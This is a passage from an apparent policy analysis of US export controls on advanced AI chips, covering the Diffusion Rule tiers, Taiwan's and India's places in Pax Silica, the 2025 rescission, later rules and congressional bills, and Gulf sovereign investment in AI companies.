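BIS put ten members of the European Union in Tier 1, sixteen in Tier 2 and one, Cyprus, in Tier 3. None of the eleven formerly communist members was in Tier 1. On the day the rule was released, two members of the European Commission, the EU's executive, objected to restrictions on "selected EU Member States and their companies" in *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič*. They argued that it was in America's economic and security interest for the EU to buy advanced chips without limits,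 because the EU was an opportunity for the United States and "not a security risk". They had already complained to the Biden administration and were looking ahead to the next one.

The Commission's underlying concern was the single market, in which goods and companies are supposed to move among the 27 members as if within one country. Under the rule, a Polish cloud company could not have used the Tier 1 exception for a data center in Germany, and a German company would have needed BIS authorization to install more than a small order of chips in Poland. In February 2025 the Commission announced plans for AI "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each. A site of that size in Poland would have needed about twice as many chips as the country's cap allowed, while a German-owned one in Germany would have needed no license.

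BIS could have replied that the EU is less unified in export control than in trade. Member states apply a common EU regulation on dual-use goods, but each issues its own licenses and enforces the rules itself, some with far more staff than others. But if chips can move easily between member states, a smuggler could buy them in Germany and take them out through whichever country checks least. Restricting sales to Poland would do little to prevent that, and it would anger a government whose help Washington needs to catch smugglers.

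Poland had particular reason to feel slighted. It spent a larger share of its economy on defense in 2024 than any other NATO member, and it hosts about 10,000 American troops. It had also just taken over the presidency of the Council of the EU, so it was chairing meetings of ministers from countries in both tiers. Its digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, criticized the decision, and the Polish government hoped the incoming Trump administration would revisit it.

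The Swiss government also took the matter up with Washington. Switzerland had opened its Alps supercomputer in September 2024 with 10,752 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips, each of which includes an H100-family processor. A second machine of that size, bought under ordinary licenses, would have used more than a fifth of the country's cap through 2027. Switzerland belongs to neither the EU nor NATO, so it had no bloc to argue on its behalf.

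None of these countries faced an immediate shortage, because small orders were exempt and the cap could be doubled. Their stronger objection was that Washington had ranked its allies without telling the lower-ranked ones what they had done wrong. Because Washington had published no test for full access, Poland could not know whether better customs checks would be enough.

The European Commission signed the Pax Silica Declaration in June 2026, according to its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). It joined this next American grouping on behalf of all 27 EU members, including the 17 that BIS had left out of Tier 1.

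### Taiwan's factories and its missing treaty

Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, which AI depends on, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026). TSMC is the best known of more than 300 Taiwanese companies that between them design, fabricate, package and test chips. Because these companies are so close together, they can jointly develop new manufacturing techniques, and the Stimson Center thinks other countries would find this hard to copy.

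BIS could have kept those factories running without putting Taiwan in Tier 1, because the rule's exception for developing, manufacturing and storing chips would have covered TSMC and the Taiwanese companies that assemble AI servers even in Tier 2. Tier 1 status added the right to build data centers of any size at home and to apply to build them abroad. American officials probably had enforcement in mind. They relied on TSMC to check who its customers really were and on Taipei to police exports from Taiwan. It would have been awkward to ask for that help while limiting how many chips Taiwan could keep.

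No treaty obliges the United States to defend Taiwan. Washington recognized the People's Republic of China in 1979 and ended its defense treaty with Taipei a year later. The Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 commits the United States to making defensive weapons available but leaves open whether American forces would fight. In *Status of Taiwan (ROC) in an era of growing tension*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Jochheim (2026) describes Taiwan as a major source of dispute between Washington and Beijing since at least 1979. Many Taiwanese place some hope in a "silicon shield", the idea that the United States will protect the island because it cannot do without Taiwanese chips.

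Only twelve countries, most of them small, recognized Taiwan as a state when BIS issued the rule. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan pledges closer cooperation with Pacific allies at PIF gathering* (2026) reports that the three in the South Pacific (Palau, Tuvalu and the Marshall Islands) signed a joint statement with Taiwan in September 2026.

Beijing also works to keep Taiwan out of international meetings. In March 2026, Taiwan withdrew from a World Trade Organization ministerial conference after the host, Cameroon, issued travel documents that called it a province of China. The German Marshall Fund (2026) describes this as the first time Taiwan had been shut out of a forum of which it is a full member. Two months later, the organizers of RightsCon, a digital rights conference, had to cancel their meeting in Zambia after Chinese diplomats pressed the Zambian government to bar Taiwanese participants.

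An export rule avoids this difficulty because the EAR lists "destinations" rather than states, so BIS could add Taiwan without asking any other government to participate alongside it. Taiwan does well when Washington grants access by regulation, but it finds it much harder to join a declaration that governments sign together.

### Taiwan's place in Pax Silica

Washington was unsure how to present Taiwan at the first Pax Silica summit, in December 2025. The State Department's press release the day before did not list Taiwan as a participant or a guest, but a department fact sheet credited it with "guest contributions", alongside Canada, the European Union and the OECD. *Taiwan made 'essential contributions' at Pax Silica summit* (Focus Taiwan, 2025) reports that Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who convened the meeting, denied that Washington had sidelined Taiwan and said Taiwanese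 representatives joined the discussions on manufacturing and semiconductors.

Helberg said Washington had not wanted to duplicate its talks with Taipei in the bilateral Economic Prosperity Partnership Dialogue. This is not very convincing, since the United States also holds regular economic talks with Japan and South Korea, and both were full participants. When asked whether Taiwan could also become a full participant, Helberg requested "a little bit of room to let sensitive conversations unfold on a bilateral basis". Concern about Beijing's reaction would explain the arrangement better than duplication does, though Helberg did not give that reason. Formal statehood was not the obstacle, since the European Union is not a state either and signed six months later.

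The bilateral forum produced the *Joint Statement on the Pax Silica Declaration and U.S.-Taiwan Economic Security Cooperation* on January 27, 2026. In it, the two sides agree to "endorse the principles of the Pax Silica Declaration" and to deepen their economic cooperation "in close coordination with the Pax Silica signatories". Focus Taiwan noted that the statement did not address whether Taiwan would become a signatory, and reported that the two sides were setting up working groups.

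Taiwanese officials presented the statement as recognition of the island's importance. The Ministry of Digital Affairs said it highlighted Taiwan's role in the AI supply chain, and the Taipei Times (2026) quoted the State Department's description of Taiwan as "a vital partner". But the wording keeps Taiwan separate from the signatories. On paper, Taiwan took on the declaration's aims without joining the governments that would decide how to pursue them.

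Little had changed by late 2026. Taiwan sent its deputy minister of digital affairs, Isabel Hou, to the second summit in June as a "non-signatory participant", according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. urges trusted partners to safeguard AI technologies at summit* (2026). Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan in the grouping, while the Stimson Center stresses that Taiwan has not signed, though American officials have hinted that it might. On November 15, ten governments endorsed a further text, the San Francisco Declaration, and proposed five working groups on subjects such as supply-chain cooperation and technology security. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) lists India, Qatar and the UAE among the ten, but not Taiwan.

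Taiwan has taken on expensive obligations. In a January 2026 trade agreement, Taiwanese companies committed to invest $250 billion in American semiconductor and AI industries, and Taiwan's government promised another $250 billion in credit to support them. The Trump administration wants domestic factories to meet 40 percent of American demand for advanced chips by the end of the president's term. Taiwan says moving 40 percent of its capacity to the United States is impossible.

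The Stimson Center reports that this campaign has weakened trust in the United States among people in Taiwan, because the United States would have less reason to defend the island if it made its own chips. The danger is not immediate, since only one of TSMC's six planned factories in Arizona was operating as of May 2026, and the Stimson Center expects American companies to rely on Taiwan for most of their supply while the others open. It also thinks that joint work on AI chips could tie the two countries more closely together. Still, Taiwan's claim to special treatment depends on an advantage in chipmaking that American policy aims to reduce, and Taiwan has no treaty to rely on if the policy succeeds.

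Taiwan is also exposed to decisions by other governments. Its chipmakers need gallium and germanium, which come almost entirely from Chinese companies, and Chinese exports of germanium to Taiwan fell to zero between 2022 and 2024. They also need helium, and Qatar, which produces about a third of the world's supply, had to halt production during the war in Iran. A group that plans for such shortages would be more useful if Taiwan took part, whatever title its delegates hold.

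### Why India was in Tier 2

India already ranked above Taiwan on other American lists. BIS moved India to Country Group A:5 in 2018, citing India's status as a "Major Defense Partner" and its membership in three of the four international groups that coordinate export controls. China has blocked India from the fourth, which deals with nuclear supplies. India also belongs to the Quad, a partnership with the United States, Japan and Australia. The same week BIS released the AI Diffusion Rule, it removed three Indian nuclear organizations from its Entity List of foreign bodies that face special license requirements.

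India is not a US ally and does not want to be one. Its governments have avoided military alliances since independence, and it belongs to both the Quad and BRICS, a group that includes China and Russia. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that Russia supplied 36 percent of India's major arms imports between 2019 and 2023. Russia also supplied about a third of India's crude oil in 2024. An American official deciding where to allow unlimited chips would have had to consider what India might do in a crisis between Washington and Moscow.

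American officials also had evidence of diversion. In October 2024, Bloomberg reported that an Indian pharmaceutical company had shipped more than 1,000 high-end Dell servers with AI processors to Russia. The same month, Washington sanctioned more than a dozen Indian companies it accused of supplying Russia's war effort. Export controls in A:5 countries are supposed to prevent such trade, so these cases gave BIS a reason to trust India less with chips than its Country Group implied. But Taiwan still got a place in Tier 1 despite its own lapse over Huawei, which involved China directly.

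A:5 status lets exporters send certain sensitive goods to a country on the assumption that its government will control them properly, whereas Tier 1 status would have let Indian companies build clusters large enough to train frontier models. India is one of the few excluded countries with the engineers and the domestic market to attempt this, so even a perfect record on diversion might not have been enough to get it into Tier 1.

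Relative to population, the cap was also much tighter for India than for most of Tier 2. It allowed one H100 for roughly every 29,000 people in India, compared with one for every 13 in Luxembourg. At the end of January 2025, the Indian government announced that suppliers would provide about 18,700 AI processors for a subsidized national service, almost 13,000 of them H100s. Under ordinary licenses, the H100s for this service alone would have used a quarter of India's three-year allowance.

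### India's road to Pax Silica

India was also missing from the first Pax Silica summit, which Taiwan attended as a guest. Asia Times described India as "notably excluded". *Pax Silica Will Under-Deliver without Further Steps*, published by ORF America, the American affiliate of an Indian think tank, called the choice of partners "a bit haphazard" and listed India and Taiwan among the worrying omissions. Relations between Washington and New Delhi were poor at the time. The Trump administration had raised tariffs on Indian goods to 50 percent in August 2025, half of it as a penalty for buying Russian oil.

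In January 2026 the American ambassador, Sergio Gor, announced that India would be invited to join, and the two countries reached an interim trade deal the following month. India signed the declaration on February 20 at the AI Impact Summit, an international meeting it was hosting in New Delhi. In *India Signs the Pax Silica*, a commentary for Carnegie India, Bhandari (2026) writes that few had expected India to join so soon. Public TV reported that Gor said at the signing that the question was "whether free societies will control the commanding heights of the global economy". Qatar and the UAE had signed in January.

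American policy and the trade relationship changed between January 2025 and February 2026, but India had not become freer or cut its ties with Russia. Bhandari regards Pax Silica as a reversal of the Diffusion Rule, because its text promises "trusted partners" access to the full range of AI technology and attaches no license requirement "yet". This somewhat overstates its effect. The declaration is non-binding and grants no license, and BIS had stopped enforcing the caps nine months earlier, so India's signature did not lift any restriction then in force. It may make a future administration slower to put India back in a lower tier, but does not prevent it from doing so.

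Indian supporters of joining talked mostly about computing power and investment. Bhandari describes the lack of computing power as the main obstacle to training Indian models. The public service that offers it cheaply runs on Nvidia and Google processors. The Week's *How Pax Silica would help India take advantage of Gulf AI infrastructure* cited the prospect of Gulf money for Indian companies, steadier supplies of processed minerals, and jobs for Indian engineers in Gulf data centers.

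The chip industry was also enthusiastic. Ashok Chandak, who heads two Indian semiconductor associations, called the declaration a "Silicon Shield" for digital sovereignty, according to The Hills Times' *India signs Pax Silica declaration at AI Impact Summit*. He borrowed the phrase from Taiwan, where it refers to a country others need too much to abandon. India is not in that position because it still buys nearly all of its advanced chips from abroad.

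The case against joining is mainly about dependence. Indian companies that build on American chips, cloud services and models could lose them if the two governments fall out again. Something similar happened in July 2025, when Microsoft cut off services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Microsoft restored the services within days, after Nayara went to court. Bhandari wants Washington to assure India it will not withdraw technology arbitrarily, and expects India to keep hedging no matter what it signs. If India does exclude Chinese companies from its AI supply chains, he thinks it will do so for its own reasons, as it did with Huawei, and not because Washington asked.

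Cost could also pull Indian companies away from the group. Many of them buy electronics from Chinese suppliers because they are cheap, and Bhandari thinks some will keep doing so for AI hardware even if New Delhi prefers domestic products. He notes that American export controls have held back Chinese competition for now, since Chinese firms short of chips are serving their home market first. India's offer to its partners is modest in chips, servers and cloud services but stronger in electrical equipment, where Indian firms are among the world's ten largest suppliers of the backup power systems and switchgear that big data centers need. Bhandari recommends that New Delhi support more companies of this kind before it expects much from the declaration.

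## What did the May 2025 rescission change?

On May 13, 2025, BIS announced that it was rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it. The announcement, BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), was a press release and did not itself repeal the rule. BIS promised a regulation to formalize the rescission and, at some later date, a replacement rule. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who runs BIS, had told its enforcement officials not to enforce the old rule, which was enough to end the country caps in practice.

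BIS said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The diplomatic concern was credible, since the European Commission, Poland and Switzerland had all complained. But Kessler promised American technology to "trusted foreign countries" without naming any or saying how a country could earn trust, so Poland, though no longer subject to a cap, still did not know what Washington wanted from it.

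The same day, BIS issued guidance on the risks of using Chinese AI chips, including Huawei's Ascend models, and on the possible consequences of allowing American chips to be used to train or run Chinese AI models. BIS therefore dropped the limits on how much partners could buy from American companies while discouraging them from buying Chinese chips.

### A rule still on the books

An American agency normally has to issue a new regulation to repeal an old one. BIS had not done so, and the Diffusion Rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of federal rules. In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether the press release was itself a rule. If it was, the Congressional Review Act of 1996 required BIS to send it to both houses of Congress and the head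 of GAO before it could take effect. Congress would then have had 60 days to reject it under special procedures.

GAO answered in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (May 12, 2026) that the planned rescission was not yet open to review, because the Commerce Department had taken none of the steps needed to carry it out. But GAO found that the order not to enforce the rule was itself a rule under the legal definition, because it applied to every exporter, had future effect and changed policy.

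Commerce had argued that the press release was only a first step toward a new regulation, citing a federal appeals court's test for whether an agency's action is final. GAO replied that this test determines when a private party can sue an agency, not what Congress may review. It also found that the order was not provisional, since BIS had neither published a draft nor asked for comments.

Commerce also argued that agencies may choose which violations to pursue, citing an earlier decision in which GAO had exempted a Justice Department memo on prosecuting people who entered the country illegally. GAO answered that the memo had not changed anyone's legal duties, whereas BIS had suspended licensing and reporting duties for a whole industry. Commerce had weakened its own case by telling GAO that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties".

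The decision had little practical force. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, note that GAO cannot make BIS enforce anything. If Congress voted to reject the non-enforcement policy, President Trump could veto the resolution.

Even so, the law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking shipments against the Diffusion Rule, because the government has five years to bring a case over an export violation. A future administration could therefore pursue a shipment made in June 2025 until June 2030, well into the next presidential term. Buyers could also be affected, because General Prohibition 10 of the EAR bars anyone from knowingly using, servicing or reselling illegally exported goods. A company that had relied on BIS's public promise would have a good defense, but a bank lending billions of dollars for a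 data center might want more certainty.

### What BIS continued to enforce

After BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement, exporters began asking whether an older requirement had lapsed too. Since November 2023, they had needed a license to send advanced AI chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China, wherever the company operated. When BIS drafted the Diffusion Rule, for the most powerful chips it moved this older requirement into the worldwide one.

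BIS answered on May 31, 2026, more than a year after the press release, stating in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the 2023 requirement still applied everywhere outside the United States. BIS was thus enforcing one paragraph of the regulations against Chinese-owned buyers and ignoring it for everyone else.

The guidance let "bona fide" data center operators go on using and servicing chips already delivered "until further notice". Rosenbaum and Levitt point out that BIS did not define a bona fide operator. A Chinese-owned company that had stocked up during the year of confusion might well have been able to keep its machines running.

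### The draft of March 2026

The Trump administration drafted a replacement but withdrew it on March 13, 2026, without publishing it. Under the draft, the government would have reviewed purchases for larger planned clusters more closely. For more than about 200,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, the buyer's government would have needed an agreement with Washington. The draft also provided for matching investment in the United States.

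The threshold of 200,000 GB300s was well above the Diffusion Rule's caps. At the rule's conversion rate, it equals about 768,000 H100s. That is 15 times what a Tier 2 country could have bought under its three-year cap, and more than twice the highest cap for any one company with national validated status.

The Biden administration had based the number of chips a buyer could have on its nationality, whereas the draft started from the size of the project. A Polish university and a Saudi one ordering the same small cluster could have expected similar treatment. This approach would have spared Washington from ranking its friends in public and let officials concentrate on the few sites large enough to matter for frontier training.

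For the largest projects, though, the draft favored wealthy buyers. If a GB300 costs around $40,000, 200,000 of them cost $8 billion, and a full match would require the buyer to invest another $8 billion in the United States. A Gulf sovereign wealth fund can do that much more easily than Portugal or Poland. The Diffusion Rule had treated democracy as at most a minimum condition for the top tier, and an investment requirement would have made democracy irrelevant.

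### From a list to separate bargains

With no replacement in force, the terms of access depended mainly on negotiations with individual governments. On the day BIS announced the rescission, Trump was in Riyadh on a Gulf tour that produced large chip agreements. In July 2026, BIS wrote a special rule for the UAE. Taiwan promised investment as part of a trade agreement, and India signed the Pax Silica declaration weeks after reaching its own trade deal.

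An administration that likes to bargain has good reasons to prefer separate deals to a published cap. Under a published cap, every government knows what it can have before talks begin, so Washington cannot easily ask for more in return. In separate deals, it can ask the UAE for capital, Taiwan for factories and India for lower tariffs. But partners cannot predict what Washington will ask for, and each new president can reopen what the last one agreed to.

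The rescission, however, let Tier 2's democracies buy chips without negotiating, while the Gulf monarchies still had to make deals. Once BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, licenses were again necessary mainly in the places that had needed them before 2025, which included the Gulf states but not Poland, Portugal, Switzerland, Israel, India or Brazil. This had little to do with democracy, since BIS had based the older list on concerns about weapons proliferation and diversion to China.

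### The rule of November 2026

BIS returned to general rules in November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes an interim final rule, effective November 19, that restores the earlier license requirements for advanced chips going to Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. These groups cover states that raise national security or missile technology concerns or are under arms embargoes. The rule also extends the requirements to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because BIS sees a risk of diversion there.

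The rule also covers remote access, in which Chinese companies rent time on American chips abroad. Exporters now need a license to supply a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parents in China or another arms-embargoed country. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), reported that BIS added the five countries to keep Chinese customers from using data centers there remotely.

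BIS does not seem to have been in charge of the drafting. In its announcement, BIS (2026) said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Agencies do not usually disclaim their own regulations this way.

This is the closest the administration has come to the replacement it promised in 2025. Unlike the tiers, it has no caps and no favored group of countries. It names the places where Washington expects trouble and leaves most others alone. Several of those places look like natural members of a coalition. Thailand is a treaty ally, and the T-12 proposal of 2020 named Brazil as a candidate for membership. Singapore was listed even though it had signed the Pax Silica declaration eleven months earlier.

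In one respect, the rule also leaves companies from close allies worse off than the Diffusion Rule's tiers would have. In the five added countries, it exempts qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States, as long as the exporter reports the sale. A Japanese or German cloud company building in Malaysia gets no such exemption, although under the Diffusion Rule it could have applied for the same universal status as an American company.

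The investment bank Jefferies estimates that the rule could cut Nvidia's data center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). If that is roughly right, much of the demand in Southeast Asia came from Chinese customers. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the backlog of orders for newer chips would protect its overall revenue.

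### Three buyers compared

The table shows how the rules applied to three companies that each wanted a large number of advanced chips.

| Buyer | Diffusion Rule as written | May 2025 to November 2026 | Since November 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish cloud company | License above about 1,700 H100s a year, subject to Poland's cap | No license in practice | Poland is not a listed destination |
| Saudi data center company | The same limits as in Poland | License for any shipment | License for any shipment |
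| Chinese-owned company in Malaysia | License, which BIS presumed it would deny | License, though BIS confirmed this only in May 2026 | License because of both its owner and its location |

The Polish company gained the most. From May 2025 it could order 100,000 chips without US government approval, although the unrepealed rule left its supplier with some legal risk. Since November 2026, the license requirement has applied to its own purchases if it rents significant capacity to a Chinese company. To expand to Singapore, it would need a license that an American competitor would not.

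The change was mixed for the Saudi company. Saudi Arabia is in Country Group D:4, so exporters needed a license to ship chips there before the Diffusion Rule, and they needed one again once BIS set the rule aside. GAO counted the rule's new license exceptions among the provisions BIS had suspended, so a Saudi hospital that could have bought a few hundred chips without a license in 2025 probably lost that option. But a large developer no longer faced a national cap and could ask for as many chips as its government could negotiate.

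The rescission gave the Chinese-owned company in Malaysia no formal benefit. Its best opportunity was the uncertainty before the May 2026 guidance, when an exporter might have believed, or claimed to believe, that no license was necessary. It could also rent capacity from a neighboring Malaysian-owned data center, which could buy chips without a license. Under the November rule, that data center now needs a license both because it is in Malaysia and because of the customer it serves.

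### Selling H200s to China

While Washington was working out how to keep Chinese companies away from American chips in Malaysia, it was also licensing chip sales to China itself. Trump agreed to the sales after meeting Chinese President Xi Jinping in 2025, and in January 2026 BIS began reviewing applications for Nvidia's H200 case by case. The chips had to pass through the United States on the way from Taiwan so that the government could collect its 25 percent as a tariff. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

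Few chips were exported at first. In July, Kessler told Congress there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). He later pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending October 25. In November, Kress said the company had stopped shipping them and had no plans to resume, but she did not explain why.

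By then Beijing was limiting the trade more than Washington was. It had restricted imports to reduce Chinese dependence on American technology. Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong because Chinese authorities would not let them in on a large scale. Several big internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. Nvidia presumably had not booked most of the Hong Kong chips as sales that quarter, since the $2.4 billion in its accounts would buy fewer than 100,000 at $25,000 apiece.

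An H200 has more memory than an H100 but the same rated performance, so if the figure is right, the stock in Hong Kong equaled twelve times what the Diffusion Rule would have let Poland buy in three years under its basic cap. American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China.

Chip sales to China weaken the idea of a bloc defined against it, mainly by making it harder for Washington to ask others for sacrifices. The entente strategy assumes that members accept costs, such as lost exports, to keep adversaries behind. Dutch and Japanese companies have given up sales of chipmaking equipment to China at American urging. That sacrifice is harder to defend in The Hague or Tokyo when the US Treasury is collecting a quarter of the value of Nvidia's sales to Alibaba. Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, argues that the Trump administration overturned a bipartisan consensus on denying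 China the best chips. Allies had built their own policies around that consensus.

Even with the sales, the bloc can still offer partners Blackwell chips such as the GB300, which are a generation ahead of the H200 and which China cannot buy. But a larger number of H200s can make up for much of the difference. By rated performance, 600,000 H200s match about 156,000 GB300s, though the H200s need far more electricity and networking to do the same work.

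Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made a broader case in April 2026, saying that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country". The reasoning is that Chinese developers who build on Nvidia's chips and software will stay dependent on them. Beijing appears to have taken this argument seriously enough to act against it. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that China would rather create demand for its own chips than keep relying on Nvidia's better ones. If he is right, Washington hurt its relations with allies in pursuit of a dependence that China was not willing to accept.

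### The bills in Congress

BIS can change its licensing policy without a vote in Congress, and in 2026 lawmakers from both parties tried to limit that power. By early December, three bills were not yet law, but lawmakers were close to attaching them to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defense bill Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The bill also addresses remote access to chips in overseas data centers. For other advanced chips, Commerce would have to send proposed licenses to Congress, which would have 30 days to block them. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, compares this to how Congress has reviewed arms sales since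 1976.

The record on arms sales suggests that the congressional review would be weaker than it sounds. To block a license, Congress would have to pass a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Congress has never stopped an arms sale this way. In 2019 it passed resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the UAE, but Trump vetoed them. The 18-month ban would be much stronger, because the president could not lift it by changing BIS policy.

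The Chip Security Act would direct Commerce to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. It would affect partners more than China, because partners' data centers would hold most of the tracked chips. Nvidia announced a similar measure at the end of November, saying it would require specialist cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can track its processors for government audits.

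The MATCH Act may matter most for a coalition. It would restrict the sale and servicing in China of chipmaking machines from ASML and the Japanese company Tokyo Electron, and would give partner governments 150 days to adopt matching export controls. Negotiators replaced a complete ban on servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement to get American permission. ASML expects about 20 percent of its revenue this year to come from China. BIS had put both companies' home countries in Tier 1, and the bill would set their governments a deadline on a matter that earlier administrations had settled by negotiation.

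The bills have advanced despite opposition from the White House, which Semafor reported in August. Versions of all three cleared the House Foreign Affairs Committee with bipartisan backing in July, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office. The last obstacle to including them in the defense bill was Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, who endorsed them on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). That day Huang told Scott's committee that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. The committee also authorized a subpoena for the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, in case he did not appear voluntarily on December 17, according to Mollman and Feldman's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

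The bills could still fail. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, successfully lobbied to remove a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the defense bill. This time Trump would have to persuade congressional leaders to drop the measures or veto the entire defense bill. He vetoed the defense bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him.

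## What do the Gulf monarchies offer an American-led bloc?

Supporters of including the Gulf monarchies in the bloc point to their money, electricity, location between Asia, Africa and Europe, and preference for American technology over Chinese. Some of these advantages are much less valuable than they seemed when Trump toured the region in May 2025, because Iran has since bombed data centers there. The monarchies also have no significant chip industry and no mutual defense treaty with the United States, and they do not choose their rulers in competitive national elections.

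### Oil money in American AI companies

Most Gulf investment in AI comes from sovereign wealth funds, which are state-owned investment funds. Gulf governments put surplus oil and gas income into them and use them to buy companies, property and shares, partly so that the state will still have an income when the world buys less oil. The largest funds in Kuwait, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the UAE together hold about $5 trillion, according to Semafor.

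Three state investors matter most for AI: Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF), the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) and MGX. PIF owns Humain, the kingdom's AI company. Abu Dhabi set up MGX with Mubadala, an older state fund, and the Emirati AI company G42 as founding partners. The table lists the three investors' main completed investments in American AI developers in the first half of 2026.

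| Funding round | Total raised | Gulf investors include | Known Gulf share |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, early 2026 | $20 billion | Humain, MGX | $3 billion from Humain |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | $30 billion | MGX, QIA | Not disclosed |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | $122 billion | MGX | Part of the last $12 billion |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | $65 billion | MGX | Not disclosed |

Hancock (2026) gives the Humain figure in *The Gulf states are betting big on AI* and adds that QIA had already bought into xAI in December 2024. Anthropic (2026) named MGX one of five co-leads of its February round. GIC (2026), the Singaporean fund that co-led the May round, listed MGX among the significant investors.

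An investor can co-lead a funding round while supplying only a small part of the money. MGX also co-led OpenAI's $122 billion round, but Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank agreed to supply $110 billion of it, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Set to Raise $10 Billion From MGX, Coatue, Thrive* (2026) reports that MGX and four other firms co-led about $10 billion of the rest. MGX was also one of four initial equity investors in Stargate, the $500 billion plan for American data centers that OpenAI announced in January 2025, but the announcement did not give each investor's share.

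American technology companies spend far more than the Gulf funds. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined 2026 capital spending plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $720 billion to $740 billion, with more than $210 billion spent in the third quarter. The seven largest Gulf funds invested $119 billion worldwide across all sectors in 2025, according to Semafor's *Gulf sovereign funds ramp up US bets*, about a sixth of what the four companies plan to spend in 2026. MGX closed a $49 billion AI fund in the summer of 2026, which would cover about three weeks of the companies' spending at the third-quarter rate. Some of the fund's money isn't from the Gulf, since MGX raised it from outside investors (Dina, 2026, *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders*).

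This comparison is a bit unfair to the Gulf, because the big four can draw on the profits of established businesses and OpenAI and Anthropic cannot. AI companies had raised $416.6 billion by July 2026, according to Ya Libnan's *UAE’s MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026), and Gulf funds regularly take part in the largest rounds. But even if Gulf investors had supplied a quarter of all four rounds in the table, which is almost certainly too high given what Bloomberg reported about OpenAI, they would have put in about $59 billion, or one month of the big four's capital spending.

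The developers can also raise money elsewhere. When Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November, investors ordered nearly seven times the shares on offer. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) reports that MGX had an unrealized gain of about $20 billion on its Anthropic stake by November 19, so at least some of what the Gulf offers is ordinary investment that has been very profitable for the investor.

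Gulf money would be worth more in a downturn. Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Amazon's free cash flow (what is left after capital spending) was negative $42.4 billion over the past year. Alphabet lost almost 13 percent of its market value in a day after its October results. If private investors lose patience with spending on this scale, a state fund that invests over decades might keep buying. This is a guess, since the funds have not yet been through an AI bust.

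### What became of the pledges

The completed investments are small compared with what Gulf governments promised around Trump's 2025 tour. CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI* puts the commitments of Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE to US-linked technology at roughly $2.5 trillion. That is half of what the largest Gulf funds own, and most of their wealth is tied up in other assets.

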